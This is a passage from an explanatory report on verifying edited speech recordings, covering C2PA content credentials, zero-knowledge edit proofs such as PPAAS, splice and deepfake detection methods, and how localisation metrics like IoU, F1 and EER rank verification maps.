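Audio was never C2PA's main concern, but the standard supports most of the necessary formats. Version 2.0 covered MP3, WAV and FLAC files, and version 2.3 added Ogg Vorbis and several actions for audio. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) states that a manifest can mark defined segments of audio. It also reports that the coalition has more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates. Those numbers measure interest in the standard, not how many speech recordings carry a manifest or how many of those manifests include the times of cuts.

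The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes a programme that tests whether products follow the C2PA standard and publicly lists those that do. Passing wouldn't guarantee a record of every cut, because the standard makes the times optional.

News about recording devices that support C2PA has mostly concerned photos and video. Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026), a blog post by a media security company, names two launches in 2025: Google's Pixel 10 phone, which adds manifests to photos, and a Sony video camera for journalists. The camera could sign the original recording of a filmed speech, but a radio reporter with a sound recorder would need a different product.

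YouTube introduced a "captured with a camera" label in 2024. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) explains that a video qualified only if every tool used between the camera and the upload, including editing software, supported C2PA. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, and C2PA says it has deep experience using Content Credentials. Neither fact shows that listeners on these platforms can see which parts of a speech an editor removed.

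A manifest has to travel with a file or a stream, which is a further obstacle for broadcasters. Kodera (2026), in the Japanese online magazine ITmedia, reports that Japanese broadcasters can't send C2PA data over the air. In the United States, the film and television engineering society SMPTE published a report on authenticity in November 2026. The report recommends more cooperation within the industry and possible new standards, according to Priestley (2026) in *SMPTE Publishes Engineering Report on Content Authenticity*. This suggests that broadcasters are still working out how to use the technology.

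### Whether to trust the editor's signature

The best argument for a signed edit history is that it makes someone answerable for it. A news organisation that signs a statement that it deleted 39 minutes between two sentences can't plausibly deny the cut later. If the statement is false, anyone with the original can show that it is. C2PA recommends adding a time-stamp from an independent service, which proves that the signature existed by a certain date. An editor who was criticised for a clip therefore couldn't correct the record and pass it off as the one published with the clip.

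An accurate and complete manifest for the *Panorama* documentary would have shown the 54-minute gap on the day of the broadcast, a year before the scandal. If the editors were only condensing the speech, as the BBC says, they might not have objected to recording the cut. But the manifest couldn't have traced the footage back to a camera, because Trump gave the speech in January 2021, a year before C2PA released its first specification. Unless an archive had signed the recording later, the software would have had to list it as an ingredient of unknown provenance, which C2PA doesn't treat as an error.

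The signature covers a declaration about the sound, and that declaration may be wrong. Software can accurately record its own cuts, but not what happened to a recording before the editor imported it. C2PA's principles limit validation to whether the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering. In *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem*, Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) similarly say that provenance strengthens accountability but people must still decide for themselves what to believe.

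*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) goes much further and advises against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. That advice is sound for a court that has only the manifest, but too strict for a journalist who has the original speech, because the journalist can use the recorded times to find each excerpt and listen to what the editor left out.

Widespread use could also harm people who don't sign anything. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Kaye and Dixon warn that the absence of C2PA data can count against a file. Someone who records a speech on an old phone would then look less credible than an editor with a signed but incomplete list of cuts. The editor of the 12-second clip would too, because the platform removed its manifest.

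A listener who has the original can check the editor's declaration against it. Without the original, the listener needs stronger evidence than a signature, such as the mathematical proof that a system called PPAAS attaches to a clip to show that it was made using only the declared edits.

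## How PPAAS proves that only declared edits were made

The idea behind PPAAS is easier to follow for text than for sound. With a quotable signature, an author signs a text once. Anyone can then quote a passage and attach a proof that the author signed those words, without contacting the author or knowing the secret key. *Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes* (Boyar, Erfurth and colleagues, 2022) builds such a scheme from an ordinary digital signature and a Merkle tree. Boyar and colleagues want newspapers to sign their articles this way, so that readers who see a quotation on social media can check where it came from.

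### A signed sentence with a word missing

Suppose a politician's office signs the sentence "And we will not raise taxes this year". The signing software hashes each of the eight words to get *h*₁ to *h*₈, then combines the hashes in pairs:

*a* = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), *b* = H(*h*₃, *h*₄), *c* = H(*h*₅, *h*₆), *d* = H(*h*₇, *h*₈)  
*e* = H(*a*, *b*), *f* = H(*c*, *d*)  
*k* = H(*e*, *f*)

The office signs only *k*. Someone then quotes words 2, 3, 5 and 6, "we will raise taxes", and attaches the signature, the positions of the words and the hashes *h*₁, *h*₄ and *d*. A reader's software hashes the four quoted words and combines the results with the attached hashes to compute *k*. If the signature matches this *k*, the office signed those four words.

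The reader also learns that a word is missing, because *h*₄ sits between "will" and "raise". In this case the reader can even find out which word, by hashing a whole dictionary and seeing that "not" produces *h*₄. This would take about a second on a modern laptop, which computes hundreds of thousands of hashes per second. Boyar and colleagues don't try to keep removed words private, so this isn't a flaw in the scheme.

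Under their definition, a scheme is secure if a forger who can have the author sign any number of texts still can't produce a valid signature for something that isn't a quote from one of them. But "we will raise taxes" counts as a quote, because its words appear in the signed sentence in the same order. A publisher could prevent this by allowing only quotes of consecutive words. Such quotes also need less data. For a text of *n* words, the quoter supplies at most 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ − 2 hashes, or 26 hashes (832 bytes) for a one-hour speech of 9,000 words.

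Redactable signatures are closely related to PPAAS, but they hide what was removed. Boyar and colleagues note that some of them don't let a reader tell whether a quote is continuous. That would protect a confidential name in a leaked document, but it would also let someone remove the word "not" from a quote without leaving a visible gap.

### Why sound needs a different kind of proof

If an issuer hashed each chunk of a recording as if it were a word, a chunk's hash would stop matching once any of its samples changed. A half-second fade, for example, multiplies each of 8,000 samples by a slightly different number.

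An editor could justify these changes by publishing the signed original. Anyone could then check the signature, repeat the declared edits and compare the result with the clip. But this would expose everything the editor had removed, such as the name of a source. Even background noise can be sensitive. Kang (2023) notes in *Fighting AI-generated Audio with Attested Microphones and ZK-SNARKs* that intelligence agencies can use it to work out where someone made a recording.

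A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common example is a cave with two tunnels that meet at a locked door, which Peggy says she can open. She walks into one tunnel while Victor looks away, and Victor then calls out which tunnel she should come out of. If she can't open the door, she has a 50% chance of being in the right tunnel each time, and about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Repeating the test therefore convinces Victor that she can open the door without showing him how.

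*Zero-Knowledge Authentication (2022)* uses a faked video to explain why Victor learns nothing more. Bill and Monica film the same game without knowing the secret, and Bill cuts out every round Monica loses. Their video looks just like one Victor might have made of Peggy, so Victor's video can't contain any information about the secret. Victor's video can't convince anyone else either, because only Victor knows that the calls were random.

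A proof attached to a clip has to convince strangers. Software therefore derives the random calls from a hash of the prover's own messages, so the prover can't choose them and anyone can check them later. Short proofs of this kind are known as zk-SNARKs. For an edited recording, the editor proves the following statement:

I know a recording *x* with a valid signature from an authorised device, and *y* = *E*(*x*).

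The published clip is *y*, and *E* is the list of declared edits. Listeners know both, but they never receive the original recording, *x*. If the editor secretly adds a sentence or makes another cut, *y* does not equal *E*(*x*), so the editor can't produce a valid proof.

### From the recorder to the published clip

*Trust the Voice, Hide the Source* (Fu, Wang et al., 2026) introduces PPAAS, which is designed to prove such statements about audio while hiding who made the recording. PPAAS has one part for the recorder and another for the editor.

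The recorder belongs to a group of authorised devices, such as all of one broadcaster's recorders. PPAAS shows that a device in the group captured the sound, but not which one. A standard way to do this is a group signature, where each device signs with its own secret key but anyone can check all the signatures with a single public key. With an ordinary device key, anyone could see that two clips came from the same recorder, so a source identified in one clip would be identified in every other clip from that recorder. Fu and colleagues found their method practical for recorders with little computing power.

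The editor's part proves that the published audio results from the declared edits. This is the main advantage over a C2PA manifest, which can omit a cut and still be valid. The listener has to trust the recorder, but not the editing software. *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) divides trust the same way for photographs, where the viewer has to trust only the device that took the picture.

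General-purpose proof software converts the whole calculation into a circuit, a huge network of additions and multiplications, and proves that every step is correct. PPAAS uses a protocol made specifically for audio edits, which avoids both this conversion and repeating work over the full recording.

A textbook technique, which is not necessarily the one in PPAAS, shows how a specialised check can save so much work. Suppose the original has the samples 4, 7, 9, 2 and 5, and the editor removes the 9. Multiply the first sample by 1, the second by *r*, the third by *r*² and so on, then add them up. With *r* = 10, the total for the original splits into three parts:

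52,974 = 74 + 900 + 52,000

The 74 comes from the samples before the cut, the 900 from the removed sample, and the 52,000 from the samples after the cut. The verifier can calculate the 74 and the 52,000 from the published clip and the declared position of the cut. The editor has to show that the hidden samples account for the rest, and that the removed stretch has the declared length.

In a real system, the editor first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the hidden samples without revealing them. The software picks *r* only after that, at random from an enormous range. An editor who had changed any other sample would have almost no chance of making the two sides equal, so one equation can replace half a million separate comparisons. The software also masks the totals with random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the removed speech.

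### The benchmark

Fu and colleagues tested PPAAS on an edit that removed 2¹⁴ samples from a recording of 2¹⁹ samples. At 16,000 samples per second, that is 1.02 seconds out of 32.8, enough for two or three words. They compared PPAAS with a general-purpose zk-SNARK that proved the same edit.

| Measure | PPAAS compared with the general-purpose system |
|---|---|
| Time to make the proof | 398 times faster |
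| Time to check the proof | 160 times faster |
| Peak memory for making the proof | Less than 1/1,600 |
| Size of the proof | 45% smaller |

PPAAS makes a proof about 400 times as fast as the general-purpose system. It also saves memory, which may matter just as much to a journalist with a laptop. Greiner and colleagues report that VerITAS, an earlier system for photographs, used up to 120 gigabytes of memory.

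A single cut is easy for a specialised system to handle, because it moves the remaining samples without changing them. A fade needs a multiplication for each affected sample, and a neural noise remover needs far more arithmetic. Fu and colleagues say that PPAAS supports a broad class of audio transformations, but the 398-fold gain is for the cut. Length also affects the work required, and a one-hour speech has 57.6 million samples, 110 times as many as the test recording.

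### Earlier proofs for edited audio

Kang built a demonstration with Kobi Gurkan and Anna Rose in June 2023. Each of them recorded a 30-second clip on a separate microphone and signed it with a cryptocurrency wallet publicly linked to their name. The wallets stood in for microphones that sign sound as they capture it, which Kang said did not exist yet. The three then cut an echo out of Kang's clip, combined the clips into one, and made a zk-SNARK showing that the result came from the signed originals. The proof kept the originals hidden, but the speakers could still be identified from their wallets.

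In *ZKMicrophone*, a prototype built around the same idea, a small Raspberry Pi computer stores the secret key and signs recordings from an external microphone. Separate software edits the sound and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each edit. The signature identifies the device's key, so ZKMicrophone lacks the anonymity that PPAAS gives individual recorders.

The music project in ETHGlobal's *zkSampler* proves that a clip comes from a particular sample and that an artist made only permitted changes, such as shifting the pitch, stretching the duration or reversing the sound. It reveals nothing else about the changes. *VerITAS*, by Datta, Chen and Boneh, likewise proves that a signed photograph has undergone only certain edits.

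A list of permitted edits is less useful for speech than for photographs, where a newspaper might allow little more than cropping and resizing. Broadcasters need to remove words, so the list would have to include removal, and removing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Even slowing the recording could make a politician sound drunk. Listeners therefore need to know which edits the editor made and where, which is why the declaration in PPAAS is important.

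### What a listener learns about a cut

Suppose someone secretly records a minister saying "We will not raise taxes this year", removes the half-second containing "not", and declares the removal. PPAAS would accept this clip because an authorised device captured the sound and the editor made only the declared edit.

Fu and colleagues promise to hide the unreleased speech and the individual recorder, but not the edits. If the declaration gives the position and length of each cut, as in the worked example above, a player can draw a verification map with a half-second gap after "will". The listener would know how much is missing and have proof that nothing else is, but still couldn't hear the "not". If the declaration contained only the word "removal", the listener wouldn't know which sentence had been cut.

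NBC's version of the Zimmerman call could have carried a valid proof as well, and the dispatcher's question would have stayed secret.

### Re-encoding by a platform

The equation *y* = *E*(*x*) applies to exact samples. When a platform compresses the clip, it changes those samples, so the proof no longer covers the audio people hear. The editor could declare the compression as one more edit, but would then have to prove every rounding decision the encoder made. A platform that converts each upload into several formats would need a new proof for each format.

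Keeping the editor's uncompressed version online would be simpler. The proof remains valid for that file, so verification software can treat it as a trusted recording and use the cross-verification methods to align the platform's copy with it. This works without the hidden original because the two files should contain the same words.

Another possibility is a proof that tolerates small differences. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) proves how far apart two image fingerprints are without revealing the private data. It uses this to catch spoofing when software recovers lost provenance data through a watermark. An audio version could show that a compressed clip still resembles the proved one, but it could miss the replacement of a short word, which may barely change the fingerprint.

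*zk-Cinema* (Frolov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves the provenance of edited video, which contains far more data than speech.

### Playing a fake into a real recorder

A forger could play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker in front of an authorised recorder. The recorder would sign the sound, and the forger would declare no edits. The proof would be valid and its statement true, because an authorised device did capture that sound.

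Photographs of a screen often show visible traces of the screen. The trade magazine RedTech argues that sound has no equally reliable clue, so a microphone has to check for a human speaker during the recording. Researchers at Arizona State University built such a microphone, OriginStory, which won a US Federal Trade Commission competition for defences against voice cloning. According to *Proving human authenticity of recorded voices* (Triolo, 2024), its sensors detect qualities that only human speech has. It should therefore reject a voice played through a loudspeaker, but it would still accept an impressionist imitating someone else.

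Signing hardware has become more realistic since 2023. Scientists at ETH Zurich have built a prototype chip for verifying sound, pictures and video at the point of capture, according to Computing's *New chip technology aims to expose deepfakes at source*. But a signature made inside the chip can't show what produced the sound that reached it.

Anonymity makes this attack harder to investigate. With an ordinary signature, a journalist could ask who owned the recorder and whether that person was at the event. If the signature identifies only a group of 10,000 devices, the journalist cannot tell whose recorder was used. And if someone extracts the secret key from a stolen recorder and forges clips with it, nobody can tell which clips were signed with that key. Some group signatures let a manager identify the device in such cases, but then a source has to trust the manager.

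### The source's privacy and the missing words

People who leak recordings have good reasons to want this anonymity. NorthSec's *Doxxing-proof authentic digital media* (2026), which describes a Microsoft cryptographer's conference talk, mentions conflict zones, protests and reporting on corruption. The talk presented a prototype that conceals who signed C2PA data.

Hiding the signer doesn't remove other clues. The Intercept (2021) warned people who leak Zoom meetings that Zoom can add an inaudible watermark to the audio and use it to identify the participant who made a recording. Zoom needs at least two minutes of sound to do this. A PPAAS proof would leave such a watermark in place. Protection is also weak if the group of devices is small or if only three people attended the meeting.

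Removing speech can also protect people. *ZK-IMG (2022)*, which describes an early system for proving edits to photographs, discusses news organisations that have to hide bystanders' faces or confidential information. In a recording, an editor might similarly need to remove a colleague's name. A listener who notices a half-second gap can't tell whether the editor removed a name to protect someone or removed "not" to harm the speaker.

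The words cut from a public speech rarely need to be kept secret. Anyone could already listen to the 54 minutes that *Panorama* skipped, so the BBC would have gained nothing from a proof that hid them.

For a confidential recording, an independent person such as a judge or a senior editor could listen to the original. Kang's demonstration publishes a hash of each original, so whoever edited the clip can't show the judge a different recording. Publishing this hash is much safer than publishing the hash of a single written word, because nobody can guess every sample of a recording.

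An editor could also prove something about the removed sound without releasing it. Awan and Collomosse do this for photographs, proving that someone took a picture near a public landmark without giving the exact location. An editor of speech could similarly prove that a removed second was quieter than a set level:

(*m*₁² + *m*₂² + … + *m*ₙ²) / *n* < *T*

Here *m*₁ to *m*ₙ are the removed samples and *T* is the limit. A pause would pass this test, but a clearly spoken "not" or a colleague's name would fail. To remove the name, someone whom both sides trust would still have to listen to the original.

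## Finding splices when there is no original to check against

Many disputed recordings carry no watermark or signature, and nobody can find an original to compare them with, so software can examine only the clip itself. It may be able to show that two stretches of speech weren't originally joined, but it can't show where either came from.

If an editor joins two genuine recordings, every sample in the clip is unaltered, as Capoferri, Borrelli and colleagues explain in *Speech Audio Splicing Detection and Localization Exploiting Reverberation Cues* (2020). The software therefore has to look for the change from one recording to the next.

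### Traces of a join

Besides the voice, a recording contains traces of the room, equipment and file format. In *Audio Splicing Detection and Localization Based on Acquisition Device Traces*, Leonzio, Cuccovillo and colleagues review methods that use these traces. The last column of the table describes what each trace would probably show if both excerpts came from the same recording.

| Trace | Sign of a join | Two excerpts from one recording |
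|---|---|---|
| Room | Echoes die away faster or more slowly | No change |
| Background noise | The noise gets louder or quieter | Little change |
| Microphone or phone model | The device colours the sound differently | No change |
| Mains hum | The hum skips part of a cycle | A skip, if the recording contains hum |
| Compression | The encoder's regular blocks fall out of step | A break, if later processing hasn't hidden it |
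| Waveform | The two waves don't meet, which makes a faint click | A click, unless the editor smoothed the join |

Capoferri and colleagues look for a change of room by measuring reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. Speech rarely leaves enough silence to hear the whole fade, so the software fits a line to the part that can be measured in short pauses. If the level drops 20 decibels in 0.2 seconds, it is falling at 100 decibels per second, and the reverberation time is 0.6 seconds. The software compares the average reverberation time before and after every possible splice position, and reports the position with the biggest difference if that difference exceeds a threshold. Since the measurements come only from pauses, they can't pinpoint a join in the middle of a sentence.

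Leonzio and colleagues look for splices between recordings made on different phones. They trained a neural network to recognise 16 phone models from the sound of their recordings. To check a clip, their software takes the network's internal description of each short window and sorts these descriptions into two groups. If the groups are far apart, it finds the moment when the description changes most, splits the clip there, and searches each part again. A join rarely falls on the edge of a window, so the software makes five passes with slightly shifted windows.

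The test used 2,560 pairs of recordings, each pair from one speaker, and included four phone models that were absent from the network's training data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of spliced clips flagged and the share of unspliced clips cleared, was 96%. It was 95% after AAC compression at 96 kilobits per second, but fell to 81% when noise was only 15 decibels below the speech.

The average error in the splice position was 0.012 seconds, but early and late errors cancel out in this average, so it understates how far off the estimates were. Most errors were under a second, but some were very large, and the standard deviation was almost four seconds.

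### Why one microphone on one day is the hardest case

Leonzio and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a join between two recordings from the same phone model. When an editor cuts a single speech, the speaker, room and background noise also stay the same, as they did in both broadcast edits. Trump gave the whole speech in one place, so the *Panorama* quotes probably had the same microphone and surroundings. NBC's two Zimmerman sentences came from the same phone call, seconds apart.

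Mains hum and compression blocks are more useful here because they repeat at regular intervals, and a cut can interrupt that pattern. In the United States, mains electricity completes 60 cycles per second. Removing 0.255 seconds takes out 15.3 cycles, so the hum skips three-tenths of a cycle. Removing exactly 0.25 seconds takes out 15 whole cycles, so the hum continues unbroken. A careful editor could choose such a cut, but most cuts would leave a skip. However, many recordings contain no usable hum, and Moussa and colleagues call this trace subtle and fragile.

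### Pointing to the splices

In 2023, Moussa and colleagues tried to avoid depending on any one trace by training a pointer network, a neural network that picks positions in its input. It reads a description of each half-second of a clip, gives every position a probability of being the next splice, and picks the most likely one. It repeats this until it picks a marker meaning no splices remain.

The training clips lasted 3 to 45 seconds, and each joined speech from a single speaker. The speech on either side of a join came from the same simulated room or from different ones. Moussa and colleagues added noise and compression to hide the joins. They tested the network on 30,000 clips with up to five splices, and calculated its score by dividing the number of correctly predicted positions by the number of positions that were real, predicted or both. If the splices are at 4 and 9 seconds and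 the network predicts 4 and 12, one position out of three is correct, so the score is 0.33.

The network's average score was 0.52 for placing splices in the right half-second and 0.70 for placing them in the right two seconds. It beat every earlier method in the comparison but still often missed splices or put them in the wrong place. For clips with five splices, the half-second score was 0.39. The scores combine joins within a room and joins between rooms, so they don't show how well the network handles the hardest case. The network also predicted almost no splices beyond the clip lengths used in training, so an analyst would have to divide a long recording into pieces first.

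### Asking whether neighbours share an origin

Both of the previous networks look for a change in the clip as a whole. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* instead compares one short stretch with the next and asks whether they have the same origin. The design has two parts. The first is a network trained to recognise which speech generator produced a recording, and it turns each stretch into a list of 128 numbers. The second reduces each list to 64 numbers, *a* and *b*, multiplies them number by number, and calculates a similarity score from all three lists:

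*a*, *b*, *a* × *b* → similarity between 0 and 1

The product helps the network detect features that are strong in both stretches. Because the network only has to determine whether two stretches match, it can also compare speech from generators that were not in its training data.

To find splices, the software takes two neighbouring half-second windows, scores their similarity, moves both forward by 0.05 seconds and repeats. A ten-second clip needs 181 comparisons. The software smooths the scores and looks for dips at least 0.38 deep and three steps wide. A dip suggests a splice, and the deepest one determines the score for the whole clip.

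Short windows are needed to find short insertions, but they contain less evidence. In a separate test on pairs of recordings, the EER was 14.5% with four-second windows and 24.9% with half-second windows. If the half-second rate also applied inside a clip, about 45 of the 181 comparisons in an unspliced ten-second clip would wrongly suggest different origins. The software therefore ignores shallow or narrow dips.

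The designers tested the method on PartialSpoof, a collection of genuine recordings with synthetic stretches pasted in. The area under the curve (AUC) for telling spliced from unspliced clips was 80% when the synthetic speech came from the six generators used in training, and 69% when it came from 11 others. At strict thresholds the method found many of the spliced clips with few false alarms, which suits forensic work, where a false accusation can do harm. It needed no spliced clips for training, which is useful because analysts rarely have many.

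The test didn't include joins between two genuine recordings, and the method would probably miss them. During training, all genuine speech counted as a single origin, so the network learned to give any two genuine stretches a high similarity score. Finding no dip in similarity on the *Panorama* clip would be consistent with that training.

### Words from a neural speech editor

Synthetic insertions should be easier to find because a machine generated the inserted sound. In older forgeries, an editor generated a word separately and pasted it in, so the voice, noise or room acoustics also often changed abruptly at the edges of the insertion. Zhang and colleagues report that detectors trained on such clips rely heavily on these edges.

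A neural speech editor generates the new word to fit the speech on either side. VoiceCraft, for example, removes the codes for the old word and moves the gap to the end of the sequence, so its network processes the new transcript and all the speech before and after the gap before filling it. According to Zhang and colleagues, this kind of editing has largely removed the edges that older detectors depend on.

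*PartialEdit* measured the effect with four neural editors. A language model changed about one word in each transcript, for example from "Please call Stella" to "Please ignore Stella", and each editor produced 43,358 altered recordings. The table gives the EER, in per cent, for deciding whether a clip contained an edit.

| Training data | Tested on PartialSpoof | Tested on PartialEdit |
|---|---|---|
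| PartialSpoof | 2.6 | 23.7 |
| PartialEdit | 23.1 | 2.1 |
| Both | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The detector trained on older forgeries got almost a quarter of the PartialEdit clips wrong. Training on PartialEdit and testing on the older forgeries gave equally bad results, so neural edits aren't simply harder to detect. The detector learns the traces of the editing methods in its training data, and it works well on both collections when trained on both. Another detector, which had to locate the new word, had the same problem. After training on one editor, Audiobox-Speech, its error rate per 20-millisecond frame was 0.1% on that editor and 22% on VoiceCraft. A forger is therefore much more likely to evade a detector by using an editor that its designers didn't have. Designers may not have access to edits from all the existing ones, since *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization* (2026) notes that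 only two of PartialEdit's four sets are publicly available.

Neural codecs cause a different kind of error. A detector trained to treat only unprocessed speech as genuine could no longer locate the new word when the words around it had also passed through a codec. Its error rate was 47%, close to guessing, but fell to 5% when the training included codec-processed speech labeled as genuine. A detector without this training might flag an unedited recording because a platform or phone app had used a neural codec.

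Newer speech-editing programs also make it harder to mark where an edit begins and ends. The software behind *VoxCanvas-41M* (2026), a collection of edited speech for training such programs, regenerates an extra half-second on each side of a changed word to avoid audible jumps. Replacing a quarter-second "not" therefore creates 1.25 seconds of synthetic speech, most of it with the original wording. *dots.tts.edit* (2026) can change a passage's delivery as well as its words, so a forger could make a calm sentence sound angry without changing the transcript.

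PartialEdit contains only replacements. If an editor deletes "not" and smooths the join, there may be no synthetic word to find.

### MIST and the search for several short words

A longer recording makes a short forgery even harder to notice. *Toward Fine-Grained Speech Inpainting Forensics* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIST, a collection of almost 500,000 altered recordings in English, French, German, Italian, Spanish and Vietnamese. A language model chose one to three replacement words that would change the meaning of each sentence, and software cloned the speaker's voice to say them. The new words lasted 0.24 seconds on average, about as long as a quickly spoken "not", and made up between 2% and 7% of a recording.

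A detector that judges a whole recording at once is nearly useless for finding splices. Vu and colleagues tested one trained on fully synthetic speech, and it gave a recording with two replaced words a 0.0001 probability of being fake. The low score is understandable because almost all of the recording was genuine.

Their alternative, Iterative Segment Analysis, uses the same detector on small pieces:

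1. It scores half-second windows that start every quarter-second, and flags those with a score of at least 0.6.
2. It joins flagged windows separated by no more than two unflagged ones.
3. It searches each of these regions again with windows of 0.15 seconds, moving by 0.05 seconds and requiring a score of 0.7. It discards the region if no window passes.

The software doesn't need to know in advance how many words someone replaced. The table shows how well it found them. A reported stretch counts as correct only if its overlap with a replaced word, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is high enough. All figures are percentages.

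| Search method | Score at IoU 0.3 | Score at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-second windows | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| The same, joined across gaps | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Iterative search | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Iterative search, detector trained on MIST | 44.8 | 29.2 |

The iterative search helps, but training the detector on similar forgeries helps far more. Even with that training, the stricter score was 33% in English and 22% in Vietnamese. One reason may be that the windows in the last step are too short. In another test, Vu and colleagues found that the detector needs about a quarter of a second of sound to work reliably, and those windows contain less.

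The 29% may also be optimistic for forgeries outside the collection, because the training and test recordings came from the same voice cloners. The software that made MIST also pasted in new words with short fades, the older technique that leaves edges. Vu and colleagues didn't test words that a neural editor had generated to fit their surroundings.

### What a positive or negative result supports

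A positive result supports only the conclusion that the sound changes at a certain point in a way that often indicates an edit. But the speaker may just have turned away from the microphone, or a producer may have removed a cough. If the software finds a synthetic word, it can't recover the original word.

False alarms also matter when edits are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clips contain a splice, and a detector correctly classifies 96% of the spliced clips and 96% of the unspliced ones. It would flag about 10 spliced clips and 40 unspliced ones, so only one flag in five would be correct. The flags would still help decide which clips to compare first with an original, if someone can find one.

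Failing to find a splice does not prove that a stretch of speech came from an original recording, as DSU Digital Sound Design's lecture notes, *Splices and Edit Detection*, warn. Zhang and colleagues say that most test collections contain clean studio recordings of one speaker, so error rates may be much higher on noisy clips from social media.

Even a perfect detector of splices and synthetic speech could not verify that a recording comes from the original. If an impressionist imitates a politician in one take, the recording contains no splice and no synthetic speech, but none of it comes from the politician. A verification map should therefore leave a stretch unverified even when it shows no sign of editing. The map can mark suspected splices with a separate warning.

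### The examiner's reply

A forensic examiner could reply that these objections are irrelevant because most evidence, such as a threatening voice message or a secretly recorded phone call, arrives without marks. Moussa, of Germany's federal criminal police, and colleagues write that analysts receive recordings from any source, in any quality and format. SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, publishes guidance for examining audio whose origin or integrity is in question. Courts have to deal with such recordings even if broadcasters start signing theirs.

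The reply is convincing for recordings like these. An examiner often has an easier task than the software had in most of these tests, because people in court may dispute one particular moment, such as the pause before a confession. Leonzio and colleagues describe an earlier microphone test that checked a known position and was right in 95% of cases. An examiner who knows where to look can also compare several seconds on each side instead of half a second, and longer windows made the forensic similarity network more accurate. But if both sides came from the same microphone on the same day, longer windows would mostly add evidence that they match.

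## Scoring a verification map

Researchers score edited speech in several ways, and the choice of score can reverse the ranking of two maps. Suppose an editor makes a 20-second clip from a long speech and inserts half a second of sound that doesn't come from the original.

| Time in clip | Sound | Source position |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 s | Original | 600–608 s |
| 8–8.5 s | Foreign | None |
| 8.5–14 s | Original | 608–613.5 s |
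| 14–20 s | Original | 3,900–3,906 s |

An all-verified map labels the whole clip verified. A chunk map comes from software that can verify only complete two-second chunks, which start at even seconds of the original. The chunk map leaves the foreign half-second unverified. It also leaves the stretch from 12.5 to 14 seconds unverified, because the clip contains only three-quarters of the chunk that starts at 612 seconds.

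### Accuracy and overlap

Accuracy is the share of the clip that a map labels correctly. The all-verified map labels 19.5 of the 20 seconds correctly, or 97.5%. The chunk map labels 18.5 seconds correctly, or 92.5%, although only the chunk map detects the insertion. Missing all 0.5 seconds of foreign sound lowers accuracy less than leaving 1.5 seconds of genuine speech unverified.

Intersection over union (IoU) avoids this if the tester calculates it for the foreign sound:

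foreign IoU = time both foreign and unverified / time either foreign or unverified

For the unverified sound, the all-verified map has an IoU of 0 and the chunk map has an IoU of 0.5/2, or 0.25. For the verified sound, the all-verified map scores 0.975 and the chunk map 0.92, which misleadingly ranks the all-verified map higher, as accuracy does. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without the name of its class.

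A different formula also goes by the name IoU. *Manipulated Regions Localization For Partially Deepfake Audio* (2025), a survey of methods for finding altered speech, gives it as:

(TP + TN) / (TP + TN + 2 × (FP + FN))

TP and TN are the amounts of foreign and genuine sound labeled correctly. FP is the amount of genuine sound labeled foreign, and FN is the amount of foreign sound labeled genuine. The all-verified map scores 0.95 and the chunk map scores 0.86. In the survey, a detector is good if it scores above one third, which requires labeling just over half of the sound correctly.

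*Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization* uses the F1 score of the altered frames, which large amounts of genuine speech can't inflate. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged sound that is foreign, with recall, the share of foreign sound that the software flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The chunk map has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.4. The all-verified map again scores 0.

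### Frame EER and range-based EER

Most detectors give each frame a score instead of a label. The tester picks a threshold *τ* and treats frames below it as foreign:

false alarms(*τ*) = genuine frames below *τ* / all genuine frames  
misses(*τ*) = foreign frames at or above *τ* / all foreign frames

The frame EER is the average of these two rates at the threshold where they are closest. With "verified" scored as 1 and "unverified" as 0, the all-verified map has an EER of 50% and the chunk map 3.8%. The EER correctly ranks the chunk map as better because each rate has its own denominator, so the half-second of foreign sound counts as much as the 19.5 seconds of genuine speech.

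But an EER is measured at a threshold that the tester sets using the correct labels. *Robust Localization of Partially Fake Speech* (Luong, Rimon and colleagues, 2025) tested one detector on three collections. Its EER was 7.6% on PartialSpoof at a threshold of 0.09, 43.3% on LlamaPartialSpoof at 0.88, and 27.6% on Half-Truth at 0.97. A user has to choose one threshold for all recordings. At 0.5, the detector flagged 99% of the fake frames in Half-Truth, but only a quarter of the frames it flagged were fake.

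Luong and colleagues therefore recommend precision, recall and F1 at a fixed threshold, with fake speech as the class to find. The choice of class also matters, because the detector's precision on PartialSpoof was 95% for finding genuine speech and 89% for finding fake speech, at almost the same EER.

The EER is also a poor measure for verification because it treats both kinds of error as equally serious. In an appendix to *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that it equals the highest expected loss over all possible mixtures of real and fake speech, if the scores are perfectly calibrated and both errors are weighted equally. A false verification gives a forged word the issuer's authority, while failing to verify a genuine word only means the listener has to check the original. A tester could instead fix the acceptable rate of false verification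 and report how much genuine speech the software still verifies.

Frame length can also change the result. With frames of 0.64 seconds, the half-second insertion in the worked clip touches two frames, so 1.28 seconds count as foreign. A map that marked 7.7 to 8.9 seconds unverified would score the same as one that marked exactly 8 to 8.5 seconds. *Range-Based Equal Error Rate for Spoof Localization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports an EER of 12.8% with 0.02-second frames but 4.1% with 0.64-second frames for the same detector scores.

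They propose a range-based EER, which replaces the frame counts in both formulas with durations:

false alarms(*τ*) = seconds of genuine sound below *τ* / all seconds of genuine sound  
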